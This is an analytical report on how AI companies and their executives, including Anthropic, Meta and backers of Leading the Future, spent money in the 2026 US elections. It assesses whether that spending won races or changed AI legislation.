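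In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a limit the February announcement had not mentioned. That makes it inaccurate to call the whole $40 million election spending, as some critics do. Meta, by contrast, created its groups to elect candidates.

Even with this limit, Anthropic's gifts may free up money for elections. If Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, it can now spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Nonprofits can also mention candidates in "issue ads" without telling anyone to vote for or against them. Anthropic's wording seems to rule out using its money for ads meant to affect a race, but outsiders can't easily check how the group applies it.

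Amodei's personal gift has no such restriction. He gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Much of the other money is hard to trace. Public First Action does not name its donors, and Anthropic is known to be one because it announced its gifts. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an allied super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC's filing would list the nonprofit but not its donors, which makes this dark money and Public First Action less open than Meta on this point.

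Public First Action also wants to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). This makes practical sense because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which is also the reason Leading the Future gives for backing candidates of both parties.

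Other donors set up their own groups. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, launched You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores by June, according to Michigan Public. That put Larsen on the pro-regulation side, but he also helped pay for the California campaign against Ada Briceño, where he was on Meta's side. A donor's position on AI therefore may not be a reliable guide to all his politics.

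Guardrails Alliance, which has support from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by October, according to Curi. It tries to make AI industry money a liability for the candidates who benefit from it. Some Democrats objected that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

### A remedy or the same problem

Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money, told Michigan Public that the fight between the two big networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The companies compete for staff, customers and investment while donors connected to each try to shape the rules both will follow. Stricter rules could also cost Anthropic less than its rivals if Anthropic already does much of what the rules require.

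The rivalry explains only part of the spending. Andreessen and Horowitz have given Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans have, and their firm invests in many companies besides OpenAI. OpenAI's employees are also divided. Some gave to Public First Action, and a staff revolt helped stop Brockman's second gift.

The networks don't always oppose each other. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) in June that the Bores primary was the only race so far in which both sides had fought. Federal filings later showed that both networks supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican.

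The Nation (2026) put Meta's groups in the same category as the other two. It accused AI companies of turning elections into a "pissing match between Big Tech billionaires" and of opposing candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby, such as Nida Allam in North Carolina and Junaid Ahmed in Illinois. Allam's case is awkward for Public First, which wants AI regulation but helped defeat her. Its network spent about $1.6 million supporting her opponent, Valerie Foushee. But Allam and Ahmed were both running for Congress, so they are poor examples to use against Meta, whose groups work in state races.

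In its September 2026 case study, Campaign Legal Center also treated the money on both sides as industry influence. It counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, including those tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the donors "Big AI". It argued that ordinary voters have less influence when a few donors dominate the debate about how to regulate their own industry, an objection that applies whichever policies the donors want. It proposed stronger disclosure and coordination rules, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

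The argument is strong on who sets the agenda. The public's complaints about AI often concern data centres and jobs, while Anthropic's February list of priorities concentrated on powerful models, chip exports, weapons and cyberattacks. A candidate who adopts that list could win help from Public First without promising much on the issues local voters raise. Anthropic's money gives its priorities an advantage, though they may be the right ones.

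Campaign Legal Center's claim that industry money drowns out the public applies less well to Public First. In polling that Anthropic cited, 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Spending to elect candidates who share this majority view can amplify it, even if the donors choose which parts to amplify.

Public First says in its defence that it is trying to help candidates who support regulation withstand a well-funded opponent. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who has donated to both Democrats and Republicans, made this argument most clearly when he told Curi that he stepped in because politicians might "feel like they can't say anything" if a rich and ruthless group would punish them for it. On this view, pro-regulation money protects legislators from the pressure Haworth described.

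That defence was more convincing in early 2026 than at the end of the campaign. By 6 November, super PACs favouring safeguards or attacking AI money had spent $44.4 million on federal races, against $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Sledge's count for Leading the Future is several million dollars higher, but even on that count the industry's side spent less. The pro-regulation groups had become powerful too, and White warned that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

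Pro-regulation groups offered little protection in the state races where Meta was spending. Most of Public First's known election money went to congressional races. A Texas or California legislator who feared Meta could not count on equal help from these groups, so the argument that they counterbalance Meta is weakest at the state level.

Several objections to Meta also apply to Anthropic. Both companies are using their wealth to influence who writes the rules for their products, and both may gain from the rules they prefer. Anthropic responds that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That position is less convenient for Anthropic than Meta's is for Meta, although export controls on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

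Demand Progress' complaint about chatbots and children applies less easily to Anthropic, because the company supports legal duties that would bind it. Rick Hasen's objection to Zuckerberg spending company money on his own political choices is also weaker against Anthropic, because Amodei made his election donation personally and the company put limits on its own gifts. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz also used their own money. But Anthropic's critics have the stronger case on disclosure, because Meta's groups name the company that pays for them, while Anthropic chose to fund a nonprofit that keeps most of its other donors secret.

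## Whether the money won elections and changed AI legislation

Meta's election results differed sharply from state to state. Its groups did badly in Illinois and lost the race they spent the most on in Texas. In California, Meta and Google funded a committee whose candidates nearly all won. None of these results alone shows that the money changed an election, and its effect on legislation is even harder to establish.

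### Illinois and Texas

Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic group, backed four candidates in the Illinois legislative primaries of March 2026, and three lost. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and sitting representative Jamie Andrade lost, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, which called the result "a dismal showing". The scorecard puts the cost at about $750,000, but the group had spent less than that nationwide by the end of March, and the figure matches what Meta gave it for Illinois.

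A super PAC funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel also backed Andrade, Kearney and Braun, the three candidates who lost. It spent more than $2.5 million in ten Illinois races. Its candidates won the other seven, and at least four of those winners were incumbents.

Forge the Future, the group Brian Baker leads, spent about $1.2 million in the Texas Republican primaries that month. Kelly Hancock lost the race for comptroller despite receiving roughly $495,000 of that money. But ten of the group's eleven legislative candidates got through their primaries, Lee reported, and the other was waiting for a special election in May.

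But eight of the eleven were House incumbents, who got little money and may not have needed it. The three state Senate candidates are a better test because they got much more, and at least two of them advanced. All ten nominees had to win again in November, when Democrats won the governorship and a US Senate seat in Texas, so the primary results do not show how many of Meta's allies will sit in the next legislature.

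### How much of the $65 million Meta's groups spent

The traceable spending is about $3.3 million, or 5% of the $65 million. The two partisan groups together reported spending about $2.05 million by the end of March, and META California spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor.

The true figure must be higher, because the partisan groups' totals stop in March and the California figure covers a single race. ProPublica's *California* lists two $2 million payments by ATEP on 17 February, but these look like transfers to the partisan groups, whose spending is already in the total. The true figure cannot exceed the $40 million left after Meta's refunds.

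Meta took the refunds after the Illinois and Texas primaries. It may have lost confidence in the spending or found fewer races worth entering. Either way, critics who count the whole $65 million as election spending overstate the amount spent.

### California

The critics' best evidence comes from California. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on legislative races. Grow California, funded mostly by Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Both backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, and almost all their candidates won, according to Wolffe. At least nine Democrats with business backing are going to the state Capitol after the 2026 elections.

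The two committees accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races, which implies a total of about $137 million. It is unclear how much of the $17 million came from Meta, whose known gift to the committee is $5 million.

The clearest case of money apparently deciding a race is Ada Briceño's loss to Mark Pulido in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election. Briceño had seemed well ahead of Pulido and had endorsements from Senator Bernie Sanders and the Working Families Party.

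Meta and other outside donors spent $9.2 million on Pulido's side in eight weeks. That was about 18 times the outside spending for Briceño, which was $500,000 from two local cardrooms (licensed gambling clubs). Pulido's own campaign spent only $600,000. He finished in the top two in June and won the seat in November.

Briceño had called for regulating AI, but the advertising did not present the race as a choice between views on it. Phoenix Project, an advocacy group critical of the spending, reports in *The astroturf network goes statewide* that Grow California spent more than $1.4 million on advertisements against her, while its advertisements for Pulido featured working-class people and his local ties. The group found that both committees took care to keep the technology industry out of their appeals to voters.

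Briceño's lead comes from her own campaign's polling, and campaigns tend to publicise polls that flatter them. Pulido might also have gained ground without help. Still, one would expect money to matter most when it is spent late and overwhelmingly on one side of a state legislative primary, where many voters know little about the candidates. It is reasonable to think the spending changed the result, though Meta shares responsibility with several other donors.

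Heavy spending failed in District 12, north of San Francisco. Jackie Elward, a progressive city councillor with union support, beat a fellow Democrat whom Grow California had backed with nearly $4 million, none of it known to be Meta's. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that the outside money arrived early and came to define the race. Elward campaigned against the spending, telling voters that billionaires should have no say in the result.

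Timing may explain part of the difference. Elward had until November to turn the spending against the people behind it, while Briceño had eight weeks. But the two races also differed in the candidates, the districts and the sums involved, so comparing them does not show why one woman won and the other lost.

### The races for Congress

CNBC found that by the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported in congressional primaries had won, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. The group had spent $1.4 million supporting Jackson going into the last week of his race. Public First Action's candidates had also won every race but one.

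That one loss was Alex Bores's, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district on 23 June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First's network spent about $15 million for him, and a wider count of pro-safety groups puts the total supporting him at $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, beat him with 39% of the vote.

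On those figures, the side with more than twice as much AI money lost. But Lasher was the favourite, and he also had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that makes $18 million against Bores or for his main opponent, nearly as much as was spent for Bores. The race is therefore equally weak evidence that Leading the Future's attack worked and that big spending is useless.

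The result did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress either. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety, and he promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the two AI companies on election night. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought Public First had lost something too, because it had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation.

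Leading the Future did much worse in November. The competitive race it spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported also lost.

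Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion piece, concluded that technology companies in general had largely lost. That conclusion fits the close congressional races much better than the California legislature.

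### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 26 decided primaries when CNBC counted. The group's influence depends on how many of them would have lost without its support, which a win rate doesn't show. A super PAC that backed 26 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without it could expect about 25 wins even if its money had no effect.

Many of its candidates were in safer races than that record might suggest. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

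The super PACs' record looks worse when measured in dollars instead of seats. White's *Election results* tracks crypto and AI super PACs together and separates competitive races from those with a likely winner. In the primaries for 88 congressional seats, the groups got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their dollars went to the winning side. They won most of the races where they spent little and lost some of those where they spent the most, much as Forge the Future did in Texas with Hancock.

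In some races, Leading the Future seems to have done more than pick likely winners. In Texas, it concentrated on open seats with crowded Republican primaries, where no candidate had the advantage of incumbency. The Texas Tribune reported that the group's Republican arm accounted for nearly half of all advertising for Chris Gober, who won the nomination for one of those seats. Gober may well owe the group his nomination, though it could also have supported him because he was already doing well.

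Political analysts told KQED that technology money in California mostly won by supporting Democrats in districts their party was sure to hold, so the industry did not win over Republican areas or swing voters. But calling these seats safe can be misleading, because the choice was often between a moderate and a progressive Democrat. A donor who decides which of them reaches the Capitol has gained a good deal.

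Voters did not necessarily endorse the donors' views on AI, either. The Tribune reported that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements in the Texas congressional primaries did not mention AI. One presented Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment that would help defeat China. If the group had thought its position on AI was popular, it would presumably have advertised it. A legislator elected this way can still vote as the donors hope, but cannot honestly claim a mandate from voters to do so.

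A Democratic wave in November defeated candidates regardless of their donors' views on AI, which makes the effect of the money even harder to judge. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in South Carolina, Texas and Kansas, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. A Republican such as Graham might have lost no matter who his donors were.

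The backlash against AI may have added to the wave. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres shaped some key races. But voters ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey that Rogelberg cited in June. Dislike of data centres can also reflect worries about electricity bills more than views on regulating AI models.

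Meta's results in primaries were mixed. Primaries are a fairer test of its money than general elections because the candidates belong to the same party, so a wave toward one party doesn't favor any of them over the others.

### Changing votes

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs mainly work to elect friendly candidates rather than change the minds of sitting legislators: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." He added that new members may have little say over policy, which depends more on the majority party and committee assignments. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, said the money would "absolutely" affect decisions in Congress, citing his own research on how political money influences members of both parties.

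If Roberts is right, and the Texas incumbents Meta supported already agreed with it and would have won anyway, the money changed nothing. If Jorgensen is right, even a small sum could make them more receptive to Meta when an AI bill comes up. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with Democrats, shares Jorgensen's view and told Lee that companies can effectively buy favourable treatment.

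It is too early to tell from the voting record whether the money changed AI legislation. The Texas legislature does not meet until 2027, and the new members in California and Congress have yet to vote on an AI bill. Meta openly chooses candidates who agree with it, so their votes for its positions would be weak evidence that the money influenced them. A good test would track sitting legislators' votes before and after they received help, and compare them with the votes of colleagues who had similar views on AI but received none.

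Critics can point to cryptocurrency as a precedent. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, after which Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, and made progress on a broader bill the industry wanted. This suggests the spending helped, but the 2024 elections also brought in a president and a Republican majority who favoured the industry. AI companies face a less friendly Congress after 2026. CNBC reported in July that Republicans had already tried and failed several times to override state AI laws.

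### Deterring bills

Sacha Haworth fears deterrence more than any other form of influence, and a super PAC could achieve it even while losing many of its races. Molly White similarly told Michigan Public before the Bores primary that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation, and that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich described Leading the Future's message as a warning that politicians who push AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets.

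Ian Vandewalker is a specialist in money and politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University. Early in the campaign, he told the Tribune that policymakers would probably at least listen to the industry and "may be afraid of making them angry". This was an informed prediction, not a report that a legislator had backed down.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul weakened before signing, is the closest thing to a test case. Leading the Future accepted the final law but still spent millions against Bores, so a politician might conclude that settling for a milder bill is safer. But CNBC reported that Hochul's changes brought the law closer to California's, which is a plausible reason for making them, and did not report that the super PAC's money had influenced her.

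Other politicians do not seem to have been scared off. Lasher ran on AI safety in the same race where Leading the Future was making an example of Bores. Doug Fiefia won in Utah after defying the White House over his AI bill. In Texas, leaders of both legislative chambers put data centres on the agenda for hearings the same month Meta's group was helping to elect their members.

The Texas hearings followed complaints from farmers, rural landowners and other residents. "Everywhere we go, people are asking us about data centers," state senator Phil King said at one hearing. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate and describes himself as "all in for AI", said data centres would have to supply their own power so that other customers' bills did not rise.

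But these politicians are the visible ones. A legislator who quietly decides against introducing a bill leaves no vote to count and has little reason to admit to being afraid. Evidence could still emerge from drafts of a bill, internal messages or former staff willing to explain why a sponsor gave up. So far, no public evidence of that kind ties Meta's election money to a changed vote, a weakened bill or an abandoned one.
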